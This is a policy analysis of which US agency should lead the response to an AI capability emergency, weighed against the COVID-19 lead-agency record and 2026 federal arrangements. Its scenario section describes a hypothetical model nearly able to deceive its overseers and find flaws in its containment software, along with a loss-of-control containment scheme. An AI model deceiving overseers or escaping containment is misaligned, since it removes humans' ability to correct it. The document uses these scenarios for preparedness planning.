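# Which agency should lead in an AI capability emergency? The candidates weighed against the COVID-19 record

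## What a lead agency does and what an AI capability emergency would ask of it

A lead agency is the body that a government names to run its whole response to an emergency and to answer for the result. Governments usually choose it in advance, so that departments do not argue over the job while the harm spreads. US plans call it the "lead federal agency". The choice for hurricanes was settled long ago. US plans also named a lead for pandemics, the Department of Health and Human Services, but in 2020 the department soon lost that role to the White House and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the government's disaster-response body. Few plans exist even on paper for artificial intelligence, and it is unclear who would be in charge if an AI company reported that its new model was dangerous.

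The general federal rules for emergencies set out a procedure for choosing a lead agency but don't name one for an AI capability emergency. The agency chosen would have many duties and few powers to carry them out.

### The job, and the difference between coordination and command

The most useful official description of a lead agency's job is in Presidential Policy Directive 44, which President Obama signed in November 2016. Robert Roller, a planning chief at FEMA, summarized it in the emergency-management journal Domestic Preparedness. Under the directive, the lead agency appoints a senior official, decides which agencies the response needs, sets objectives and priorities, looks for gaps, works with states and private companies, keeps reports coming and acts as the main public spokesperson. In short, a lead gathers information, sets aims, assigns tasks, settles disputes and speaks to the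 public.

Assigning tasks and settling disputes are the hard parts of leading. Directive 44 creates no new authority, and as Roller explains, the limits on most departments' emergency powers stop one cabinet secretary from directing the work of another. A lead agency under the directive is therefore a coordinator, which can seek other agencies' agreement but cannot order them to act. If the energy secretary turned down a request from the commerce secretary, the commerce secretary could do little more than take the dispute to the president.

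The response to the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, shows what happens when it is unclear who leads. *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a hearing at which Senator Barbara Mikulski asked who was in charge of the clean-up. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency answered that the Office of Homeland Security had overall responsibility, while local responders were responsible on the spot, which on Capitol Hill meant the Sergeant at Arms of each chamber. In fact, the Capitol Police had run the first couple of days without any incident command structure, and the board that oversees them had then hired an outside consultant as incident commander.

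During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the homeland security secretary designated Admiral Thad Allen as National Incident Commander to lead the response. Oil spills have their own plan, which runs from the top down, and it conflicted with the general federal approach, in which localities lead and the federal government supports them. Allen said afterwards that trying to reconcile the two during a major disaster was "not a good business practice".

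### The rules in force

FEMA's own authority to lead comes from the Stafford Act, the main US disaster-relief law. When the president declares an emergency or a major disaster under the act, FEMA leads the federal response and has something close to command over other departments. It can issue a "mission assignment", which directs another department to do specific disaster work, paid for from the Disaster Relief Fund.

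An AI emergency fits the act badly. Since 1988 a "major disaster" has meant a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An "emergency" is much broader, covering any occasion on which the president determines that states and localities need federal help to save lives or protect property, health and safety. A president could probably stretch that to cover a rogue or stolen model, but presidents have not always been willing to read it so broadly. George H. W. Bush refused Alaska's request for an emergency declaration after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, and the mayor of Valdez told Congress that he did so because people had caused the disaster. The act is also meant to supplement state and local efforts, and states are doing little to prepare for a dangerous model in a company's data center.

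Outside the Stafford Act, the governing plan is the National Response Framework (fourth edition, 2019), which is always in effect. The president may designate a lead agency, or the agencies involved may agree on one. Directive 44 provides the same two routes, through which a department other than Homeland Security can lead, and gives the lead agency the duties Roller lists. FEMA supports the lead agency on request, but under the framework the lead agency reimburses it, which is a real cost for a small agency.

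According to Roller, the lesson behind the directive was that the agency with the most statutory authority over a type of incident should lead the response. This rule identifies a lead agency for a disease or a radiation leak, but it gives only several weak candidates for a dangerous AI model, and most of the disagreement about AI emergencies starts from that problem.

An older order, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 of 2003, complicates matters further. It makes the secretary of homeland security the principal federal official for domestic incidents and requires the secretary to coordinate the federal response when any one of four conditions holds. One condition is that more than one department has become substantially involved, which would happen within hours in an AI emergency. Yet the published text also leaves every other department's authorities unchanged. In the 2009 influenza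 pandemic, the homeland security secretary used the directive to act as spokesperson while the health department was the lead agency, and the official review noted the confusion. Writing almost twenty years after the directive, Roller found no major incident since 2009 outside the department's core work in which the secretary had taken overall charge.

All of this has been under review since March 2025, when President Trump told the national security adviser in the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) to review the preparedness directives, including Directives 5 and 44, and to recommend within 240 days, by November 2025, which to revise, rescind or replace. The order also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days. The president issued it about a year late, on June 23, 2026, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026).

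The strategy does not replace any of the directives or assign a lead agency for anything. The Congressional Research Service, in a report dated the next day, treats the framework and both directives as in effect, and no public order since then appears to have replaced them. In late September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services", as Gardner (2026) reported in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*. His memorandum cannot alter a presidential directive, but it does shift FEMA's description of its role toward coordination.

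The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) could be read as either including or excluding an AI capability emergency. It reserves federal effort for events that no state can manage alone and no private body can coordinate, and a runaway model would surely qualify. But it also calls for planners to set aside "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and a skeptical official could put a runaway model in that category. The document mentions AI only as something to build and use.

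### Four kinds of AI capability emergency

An AI capability emergency is a situation in which new AI abilities, or the theft, misuse or loss of control of a powerful model, threaten serious harm faster than ordinary policy can respond. The government was still drafting its terms in 2026. At a May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management* on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI testing center, CAISI. One covers attacks on AI systems, including model theft. The other covers misuse and malfunction, and its working definition requires that an AI system "caused harm". A model newly found to be dangerous that has not yet hurt anyone fits neither category, although a quick response would do the most good in that case.

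**A sudden jump in ability.** *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose existing model already doubles or triples the speed of its research. Its next model speeds research up about tenfold. Tests suggest that the new model is nearly able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and can find flaws in its containment software. The company continues because it fears a less careful rival. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call.

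On the first day, a lead agency would have to determine whether the alarm is justified. It would need the test results, government testers with direct access to the model, and an agreement with the company on whether staff keep using the model in the meantime. Only the company knows how many copies are running, who can reach them, what the failed tests looked like and how worried its own safety staff are. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, Akash Wasil, the lead author of that scenario, pointed out another gap. The AI executive order then in force set up tests for dangerous abilities but left open what the government should do when a model failed one.

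**Theft of a model.** A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the owner cannot recall the copy. The first day's work is to learn whether the thief got a complete copy, shut the intruder out, preserve evidence and warn other developers whom the same intruder may have reached. The company holds the access logs and knows which version was stolen, whether the safeguards are in the weights or in separate software that the thief did not take, and how much computing power the thief would need to run the model.

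Theft of a model is the one case that already has designated lead agencies. In Presidential Policy Directive 41, the White House (2016) established three for significant cyber incidents. *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response* (Dark Reading) lists the FBI and its cyber task force for dealing with the threat, the Department of Homeland Security for the affected systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence support. That division doesn't cover what the stolen model can do. In June 2026, President Trump also directed agencies to guard frontier models, the most capable ones in existence, from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

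**Mass misuse.** In this kind of emergency, the model works as designed, but many people, or a few determined ones, use it to cause harm. Raunak and Cihon give the examples of a state that runs a hacking campaign through multiple accounts with an AI provider, and a criminal who gets help with a biological weapon. Wasil imagines someone finding a technique that gets such help from a publicly released model, leaving the government little time to act before the technique spreads. The lead agency must find out whether the technique works for anyone who tries it, get the company to block it or withdraw the model, and warn likely targets. Public warnings need care, since a precise one would teach people the technique. The company holds the conversation records, the account details and the count of people who have already succeeded. If it had published the model's weights for anyone to download,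 it could not withdraw the model, and much of that information would not exist.

**Loss of control.** *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Responders spend the first day on containment, and Gruetzemacher would have them target what the system needs to keep running, which at global scale means data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. The measures rise with severity, from isolating particular machines, through denying the system computing power and splitting up networks, to shutting down critical infrastructure and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Containment also has to stay in place until the threat is gone, because lifting it early would bring back the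 original danger.

This is a theoretical scheme designed for the most extreme cases, and a real incident might be much smaller. The response to even a small one would depend on information that only the developer could provide quickly: which passwords and systems the model could reach, what it was doing when staff lost track of it, and how to tell its activity from ordinary traffic. The lead agency would also need people with the authority to order a network or power supply shut off, and those people work in different departments and companies.

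### How this differs from a pandemic

Wasil's essay treats pandemic planning as a model for AI, and much of it carries over. Both kinds of emergency call for a clear chain of command, plans that officials have drilled, and quick access to the president. The essay also notes that scientists understand viruses much better than they understand frontier models, and that dangerous biological research is regulated while AI development mostly is not. AI threats are also more varied, as the four cases above suggest.

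The most important difference from a pandemic, when choosing a lead agency, is where the emergency comes from. Evidence about a new virus turns up in hospitals and laboratories in many countries, and no one owns it, whereas evidence about a dangerous model starts inside one of a few private firms. That firm has commercial reasons to keep going and may be unsure what it has found. A health agency that is slow to hear from one hospital can ask another, but a lead agency for AI may have only one source. That is why Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with company staff, inspectors placed inside the firms and a hotline with trained people on it. An AI emergency may also be easier to stop at its source than a virus, because one call might be enough to switch off a model that is still on its developer's machines, if the developer agrees or the law compels it.

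The other difference is that some AI emergencies would move much faster. In 2014 the government confirmed the first Ebola case in the United States on September 30, and seventeen days later President Obama was meeting health and security officials to coordinate the response. Some AI emergencies would not allow that much time. Gruetzemacher warns that certain losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidental ones. By the time the lead agency got involved in such a case, a machine or the company's night shift would already have made the important decisions, and the agency's influence would come mostly from what it had arranged beforehand.

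However, an AI emergency would not usually unfold within hours. A series of test results would give warning of the jump in ability that Wasil and colleagues describe, and Gruetzemacher also counts slow dependence on AI systems as a form of lost control. The Year 2000 computer bug was a technical emergency with a fixed date, and President Clinton set up a council on it in February 1998, almost two years ahead, with FEMA chairing its group on emergency services. A lead agency for AI has to be ready for fast emergencies without assuming that every alarm signals one.

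### Four tests for a lead

The pandemic record suggests four questions to put to any candidate.

- Displacement: would the body keep the lead? It passes if, a month into the crisis, the body named in the plan is still the one to which the president and the other departments turn for decisions.
- Authority: can it give binding orders? It passes if it can point to a law or a presidential delegation that obliges another department, or an AI company, to comply the same day.
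- Expertise: does it understand the problem? It passes if its own staff can read a company's test results, repeat the important ones and judge whether the alarm is real without taking the company's word for it.
- Rehearsal: has it practiced? It passes if the officials who would take the call have already worked through a realistic case with the companies and departments involved, and have fixed what went wrong.

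## Who was meant to lead against COVID-19 and who did

Well before 2020, US law and federal plans had settled who would lead against a pandemic. Under the Public Health Service Act, the health secretary "shall lead all Federal public health and medical response to public health emergencies". *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the plans that officials based on that provision. The Pandemic Crisis Action Plan, drafted in 2013 and revised in 2018, made the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) the lead agency for the whole government. A 2017 annex on biological incidents also assumed that HHS would lead when the president had not declared an emergency under the Stafford Act.

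The act covers only the public health and medical response, but the plans also made HHS the lead agency for work outside it. Much of what a severe pandemic requires is of this kind, such as finding masks on the world market and flying them in, or supporting people who cannot work. HHS had no power over the departments that would do these jobs. FEMA did have such power once the president declared a disaster, but the plans gave it a supporting role, and some of its regional offices had no pandemic plan. FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), which assesses the agency's own work from January to September 2020, describes the two sets of powers as "parallel and overlapping".

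### Crimson Contagion, the 2019 rehearsal

HHS tested this arrangement months before the pandemic in a four-stage exercise called Crimson Contagion (City of Chicago, 2019). HHS staff held a discussion exercise on January 23 and 24, 2019, and Chicago and Illinois officials held another on April 10. A federal seminar on May 14 and 15 brought in the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum and staff for national security policy. The main exercise ran from August 13 to 16.

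In the scenario, H7N9, a bird flu, had begun to spread steadily from person to person. Tourists caught it in China and carried it home on commercial flights, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. Planners projected that 110 million Americans would fall ill, 7.7 million would be hospitalized and 586,000 would die. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organizations.

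HHS's own *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), released that September in response to a freedom-of-information request, found that the laws assigning the department the lead were insufficient and partly in conflict with one another. The department also had no funding source large enough for a severe pandemic. Other federal agencies were unsure of their roles and of how HHS's leadership would fit with FEMA's emergency system, which left HHS without a defined structure for running the response. States had trouble working out where to send requests for supplies, and cities and states made separate decisions about closing schools.

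Little changed in the five months between the exercise and the first American case. In September 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on producing better flu vaccines faster, which the White House later cited as its response to the exercise. The order did not address which agency should lead. HHS dated the after-action report January 2020, the month the virus arrived. When planners rewrote the action plan in March, they kept HHS as the lead and FEMA in support.

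In 2018, before the exercise, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already warned that the country could have a "fragmented" response to a pandemic and asked for an agreed process for joint decisions. Good Morning America's *Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018* quoted GAO official Chris Currie as saying that agencies often fail to take the concrete steps that would close such gaps. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 interagency exercises between 2009 and 2019 on threats such as anthrax attacks and flu pandemics, but found that the agencies did not routinely study the results together to spot recurring problems.

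### From the health secretary to the vice president

On January 29, 2020, the White House announced a Coronavirus Task Force led by the health secretary, Alex Azar, and coordinated by the NSC. The pandemic plans contained no such body, but the choice of chair was consistent with them and with the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, which already had the health secretary chairing the committee on biological threats. Azar declared a public health emergency on January 31. At that point he was leading in practice, as the law and the plans intended. FEMA's later account calls the task force the vice president's and omits Azar's first month, but the January announcement named Azar as its leader.

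The arrangement lasted exactly four weeks, until February 26, when Trump announced that Vice President Mike Pence would lead the whole government's response. Azar said at the same press conference that he was still the task force's chairman, but Pence now directed its work. Trump needed no new law to make this change. As Lee and colleagues point out, under the National Response Framework the president leads the federal effort in any type of incident, so a president can always take back authority that the plans delegate.

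HHS was still formally the lead federal agency, but a fact sheet that FEMA (2020) issued on March 4 shows how little power that gave it. Without a Stafford Act declaration, HHS could request specific help from another department under the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another. It had to sign a memorandum with each department and reimburse it. HHS had a Public Health Emergency Fund, but Congress had left it almost empty for years. An $8.3 billion spending law on March 6 eased the money shortage but gave HHS no more power over other departments.

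FEMA had a peripheral role in the response. It was getting more than 50 teams ready to help the states, but it had no seat on the task force and said it was not preparing for a Stafford Act declaration. When a House subcommittee invited it to testify, it declined, explaining that there was not much it could say.

### The week of March 13

Two documents dated March 13 assigned leadership of the response. The rewritten action plan named Vice President Pence to lead the government's effort and HHS as lead federal agency, with FEMA helping to coordinate if HHS asked. The government never officially published the plan, but *The New York Times* did. In the other document, a letter declaring a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, Trump told FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, to "coordinate and direct other Federal agencies" in providing disaster assistance, subject to HHS's role as the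 lead. Together, the documents gave HHS the title of lead agency, gave FEMA the power to direct other agencies and the Disaster Relief Fund to pay for it, and put Pence above both.

Five days later, on March 18, Trump and Pence told Gaynor that FEMA would lead, and it took over on March 19. FEMA, founded in 1979, had never led the response to a pandemic before.

Accounts of the change differ on the details. *Coordinating the Federal Response*, a Department of Homeland Security web page, says Pence designated FEMA on March 19. FEMA's assessment says in one place that the president and vice president informed Gaynor and in another that the task force directed the change. It also says that governors learned of the change in a video conference with the president on March 19. Bloomberg Law reported that Trump was expected to explain FEMA's role on that call but did not, and that Pence had described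 the decision at the White House earlier that day. Lee and colleagues cite FEMA's later assessment for the change, but no written order.

Within two days, HHS, the department named in the plan, went from being one of the bodies FEMA was leading for to being FEMA's adviser. On March 19 Folmer and Margolin (2020), in *Where has FEMA been during coronavirus response?*, an ABC News report, quoted FEMA as the lead coordinator "on behalf of HHS and the White House task force". They also wrote that FEMA officials had refused since the weekend to give one concrete example of what the agency had done beyond planning. By March 21, according to FEMA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Pandemic* (2020), an advisory with talking points, the agency was leading operations on behalf of the task force alone, and HHS was supplying "subject matter expertise".

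HHS officials still took part in the decisions. On March 20, HHS and FEMA set up a Unified Coordination Group to make operational choices, mainly about where to send scarce supplies. Gaynor led it, and the other three principals came from HHS: its assistant secretary for preparedness, its assistant secretary for health, and the head of the influenza division at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). HHS also moved eight task forces, on matters such as testing, laboratory supplies and medical stocks, from its own operations center to FEMA's. HHS and Defense Department experts continued to run them at first.

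The move was hard on the staff. FEMA's operations center has a standard layout that emergency managers learn in training, and the eight task forces did not fit it, so the two structures ran side by side. Senior officials told FEMA's interviewers that the lines of authority were clear. Many of the staff below them had read the March 13 announcement naming HHS as the lead but never heard about the March 18 conversation, and they did not know who could decide what. Some could not tell which questions had to go to the coordination group. A new process for clearing public statements also caused confusion. Because FEMA was judging itself, these admissions are more credible than the same document's praise for how well FEMA and the White House worked together.

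Part of the lead then returned to HHS. FEMA had to prepare for hurricane season, and on June 15 the task forces became working groups under an HHS coordination cell. HHS and the Defense Logistics Agency, the military's supply arm, took over work on medical supplies. FEMA kept a large role, and its operations center stayed at the highest level of activation for 426 days. The White House had directed the overall response since February 26 and continued to do so. On his first day in office, January 20, 2021, President Biden created a White House COVID-19 Response Team under Jeffrey Zients.

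### How the disease-control agency lost its standing

HHS's claim to lead rested on expertise, and most of that expertise was at the CDC. In the first week of February 2020, the CDC sent state laboratories a faulty test for the virus. Within days, many of them reported that one component gave positive results on samples containing no virus. A later CDC analysis found contamination in one part of the kit and a design flaw in another. Other laboratories could not quickly offer their own tests because, under the emergency declaration, those tests first needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration, which relaxed that rule on February 29. For most of February, the country could test very few people outside the CDC's laboratories, while the virus spread.

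The CDC then lost much of its control over public communication. On February 25 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, told reporters that the virus would spread in American communities and might severely disrupt daily life. Share prices fell and the president was angry. He appointed Pence the next day, and *The New York Times* reported on February 27 that health officials would have to clear public statements with Pence's office. After a telephone briefing on March 9, the CDC held no others until late May, while the White House held briefings almost daily. In July HHS told hospitals to send their COVID-19 figures to a new department system instead of the CDC. In August the CDC's website began advising that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test after exposure. The change came from officials above the agency, and the CDC reversed it in September.

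The order of events matters to anyone who would choose a lead agency for its expertise. The CDC's faulty test came before the political interference and lost the agency the goodwill that might have protected it. The CDC fell silent afterward because the White House sidelined it, largely over Messonnier's accurate but unwelcome warning rather than the test.

### Britain, where the lead moved too

The United Kingdom had the same kind of plan. Each major risk has a "lead government department", and for a pandemic it was the Department of Health and Social Care. In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local authorities and prisons tested the plan in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. They worked through the seventh week of a simulated flu pandemic that could infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The official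 report judged the country's readiness "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". By June 2020 the government had fully acted on eight of the report's 22 lessons. Officials had set some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

In January and February 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. Prime Minister Boris Johnson first chaired one on March 2. In mid-March Johnson set up four ministerial groups, and Hancock ran only the one on health. By the summer Downing Street had replaced them with two cabinet committees, supported by a COVID-19 taskforce in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The health department kept only the health work, much as HHS had.

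In its first report, in July 2024, the public inquiry into the pandemic blamed the lead-department model as well as the people involved. It recommended that the Cabinet Office, rather than a lead department, take charge of emergencies that affect the whole of society.

### Taiwan and South Korea, where it held

Taiwan opened its Central Epidemic Command Center on January 20, 2020, the day before it confirmed its first case. The head of its disease-control agency ran the center until January 23, when the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, took over, as the law provided for a more serious threat. Chen stayed in command when the government raised the center to its highest level on February 27, and he left in July 2022 to run for mayor of Taipei. Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020.

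Chen had broader legal authority than Azar. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, Taiwan had built a standing national command center for health emergencies, and its Communicable Disease Control Act lets the government appoint one commander who can direct agencies at every level, state-owned companies and private organizations. Chen could give orders to the transport ministry, while Azar could direct no department but HHS. Taiwan had also written down the steps for escalating its response beforehand, so the planned leader's authority grew as the epidemic worsened.

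South Korea is a more mixed case. An outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015. The embarrassed government then raised the head of its disease-control agency to vice-ministerial rank, gave the agency wider powers to trace contacts, and created a quick route for approving new tests. On December 17, 2019, the agency held an exercise about a family that returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia, and used it to work out how to identify an unknown virus. In late January it met test manufacturers, and it had an approved commercial test by February 4.

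On February 23, with a large outbreak under way in Daegu, South Korea's prime minister took the chair of the government's central disaster headquarters. The disease-control agency, the planned expert lead, kept running disease control while the prime minister led everything else. Its director, Jeong Eun-kyeong, kept giving the daily briefings. In Washington or London, such a move by the head of government would have counted as displacing the planned lead. In September the government made the agency more independent. South Korea had counted about 900 deaths by the end of the year.

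These two countries differed from the other two in several ways. Both had been through a recent epidemic that frightened voters and officials into paying for reforms. Their laws and plans set out what would happen as the situation got worse. Their experts also did well early on. A president or prime minister has little reason to replace a lead agency whose approach is working, so it is hard to tell how much a firm lead produced the early success and how much it resulted from that success. Both countries are also much smaller than the United States and have no states with their own public health powers.

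### What the record supports on the four tests

HHS failed the displacement test set out earlier. Less than a month after Azar declared the emergency, the president had turned to someone else to lead the response, and the department formally lost the lead three weeks later. In Britain, which has a different constitution, the lead also shifted toward the head of government. This is fairly strong evidence that a health department will struggle to keep the lead once an emergency reaches into every part of life. The evidence is weaker for lead agencies in general, since Taiwan's kept the lead and South Korea's partly did.

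The lesson about authority is the best documented. HHS had to request help from other agencies and reimburse them, while FEMA could direct them, and the lead went to FEMA. Taiwan's law gave its health minister similar power, and the minister stayed in charge. But authority does not make an agency independent. FEMA led "on behalf of" a White House task force throughout, and some states that thought they were getting too little bypassed its regional administrators and went to the White House, which FEMA says often happens in disasters.

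Expertise mattered less for holding the lead than the planners had assumed. FEMA knew little about viruses and borrowed the expertise it needed from HHS, which caused some confusion. The CDC lost its standing within weeks despite its expertise. Expertise probably protects an agency's standing only if its first visible work succeeds, as South Korea's early testing did. This interpretation rests on one failure and one success, so it should carry less weight than the lesson on authority.

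Surprisingly, HHS had practiced five months earlier with most of the right people, and the exercise had exposed the weaknesses that later undid it. Britain had done much the same in 2016. Neither country made the fixes. The South Korean exercise was tiny, but it involved the people who would do the work, and they came away with a method they could use. The pattern across countries is strong, but nobody can know whether HHS would have kept the lead if it had acted on its own report.

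A rival explanation for what happened in the United States is that Donald Trump caused it, and much of the detail fits. The plans did not include the January task force, Trump dropped the lead named in the March 13 letter within five days, and the pressure on the CDC followed a warning he disliked. Another president might have left Azar in place for longer or announced the change to FEMA properly, and would probably have let the CDC speak.

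The same explanation accounts less well for the larger pattern. GAO and HHS's own exercise had identified the weakness before the pandemic. Biden, who had good reason to do things differently, also ran the response from a White House team. In October 2022 his administration changed the governance of biodefense, a step that GAO connected to the need for "institutionalized leadership". A June 2020 paper from the Senate health committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Congress's laws had not fully anticipated a pandemic on this scale. Thomas Russo, a former public health emergency manager who quotes the paper in Domestic Preparedness, wanted Congress to name the lead agency in law so that each administration would stop inventing new structures. Naming an agency would not have been enough by itself, because the Public Health Service Act already named one for the medical response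 and Trump moved the lead without amending the act.

The president's choices explain the timing and disorder of the change well but its direction poorly. Nobody has tested this properly. Currie told Federal News Network that there had been no comprehensive federal after-action review of COVID-19. The fullest official account of the handover is still FEMA's, which leaves out what every other agency did.

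## Who handles AI emergencies in Washington in 2026

In 2020 the United States had a pandemic plan that named a lead agency, but the president departed from the plan. There is no such plan for AI. During 2026 President Trump assigned parts of AI security work to several agencies, including the Treasury, the NSA (the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency inside the Defense Department) and CISA (which defends civilian government networks). In October he put a White House task force above them, but no published document makes anyone responsible for running the response to an AI capability emergency.

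### Mythos and the Treasury

The current arrangements began as a reaction to Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June guide from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, describes the official response. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the model's abilities as a "step function change", called in the chief executives of the largest banks. Before the release, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about how secure their models were. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined meetings with Anthropic and Bessent and reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach that the government later adopted.

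None of them appears to have used an emergency power. The Treasury has long been responsible for protecting banks and financial markets from attack, which gave Bessent a reason to call the banks but no authority over an AI company. Six months earlier the department had very little to do with AI policy, and Horizon doubts that many observers would have predicted its new role. It gained that role because its secretary moved quickly and the president listened to him.

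The account of April in Horizon's guide mentions neither CAISI nor CISA, the bodies a planner might have picked. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, already had voluntary agreements with the leading developers, and CISA was responsible for warning infrastructure operators about software flaws. Both may well have worked on the model out of public view, and that work could be missing from the guide because it relies heavily on press reports, which tend to follow cabinet members.

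### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Pompilio (2026) noted in Lawfare, in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, that the text barely differed from a draft Politico had published on May 22. The order formalized the role the Treasury had improvised in April.

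The Treasury had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several teams may find the same flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and organize the distribution of patches. The Treasury must consult the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, who heads a small White House office on cybersecurity. Companies can choose whether to take part.

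The NSA's director received the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model can receive that label. They also had to design a framework through which a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

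A company that learns its model is covered has no new duty under the order. Taking part in the framework is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to require a license or approval to release a model. The threshold is also based only on cyber ability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or deceive the scientists overseeing it, might never cross it.

CISA has the most operational work. The order told it to issue binding directives to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, to expand services that provide AI-enabled defensive tools, and to help states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain those tools. Nothing else in the order lets an agency tell others what to do, and the directives apply only to civilian federal networks.

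The order does not name CAISI, but the three lead agencies consult its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, among other offices, on the benchmark and the framework. The order also assigns the NSC no role, although CISA must consult the national security adviser on its directives. According to Horizon, the office of the national cyber director reportedly did much of the drafting, and the NSC's cyber staff was not central to it.

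This division of labor is workable in ordinary weeks but leaves a gap in an emergency, because the three agencies share responsibility for frontier models and none outranks the others. If the NSA wanted to keep a dangerous finding secret and CISA wanted to warn hospitals, somebody in the White House would have to choose, and the order doesn't identify who.

### The national security memorandum

Three days later, on June 5, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Trump addressed it to fifteen officials, not including the commerce secretary, who ultimately oversees CAISI.

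Most of the memorandum is about buying and using AI faster, but several of its tasks relate to emergencies. The NSA's AI Security Center, working with the defense and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence, was to partner with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, running joint exercises in attacking AI systems, vetting staff and securing data centers. The same intelligence and defense officials were to write a joint strategy on AI risk, and the government's personnel office was to start building a reserve of outside AI experts. All of this was due within 120 days, by early October.

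The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but it never uses the term again or assigns the job to anyone. The definition is also narrow. It covers preparing for, detecting and repairing cases in which an AI system performs worse than it should, or loses or leaks data, whether by accident or through an attack. This includes a military system that malfunctions or that an enemy has tampered with, and it roughly fits the theft of a model, as a kind of data loss. It does not cover a model that is newly dangerous even though it works as it should.

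A classified annex was due by early September and could in principle name a lead agency, but a secret assignment would be of limited use. In March 2020, an unannounced change of lead agency confused many of FEMA's own staff. The night shift at an AI company would know even less about a classified appointment.

In the memorandum, Trump directed the national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to stop a supplier from cutting off the armed forces during a conflict, but the clause could delay the response on the first day of an AI emergency. The quickest remedy for a dangerous model may be for its developer to switch it off everywhere, and the developer might first need permission to switch off military copies. The memorandum doesn't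 specify which official would give that permission.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, and many of them signed a voluntary accord on policing their own technology. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury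 secretaries and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, among the other members.

The June order gave its main jobs to three agencies, but four months later none of their heads was among the task force's leaders. The Treasury secretary was an ordinary member, and the NSA was represented at best through the Pentagon. No published order appears to have withdrawn the June assignments. The White House put a new group over the agencies, much as it had with the coronavirus task force in 2020, but this time it did so before any emergency.

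Trump wrote on social media that the group's job was to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The group held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day deadline (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has until about February 12, 2027, to finish a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

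The task force commissioned part of its analysis from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will assess risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and dual-use applications, and in "model control and accountability". Sacks co-chairs the council, whose members include Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the investor Marc Andreessen. They know the industry well and have large financial stakes in it.

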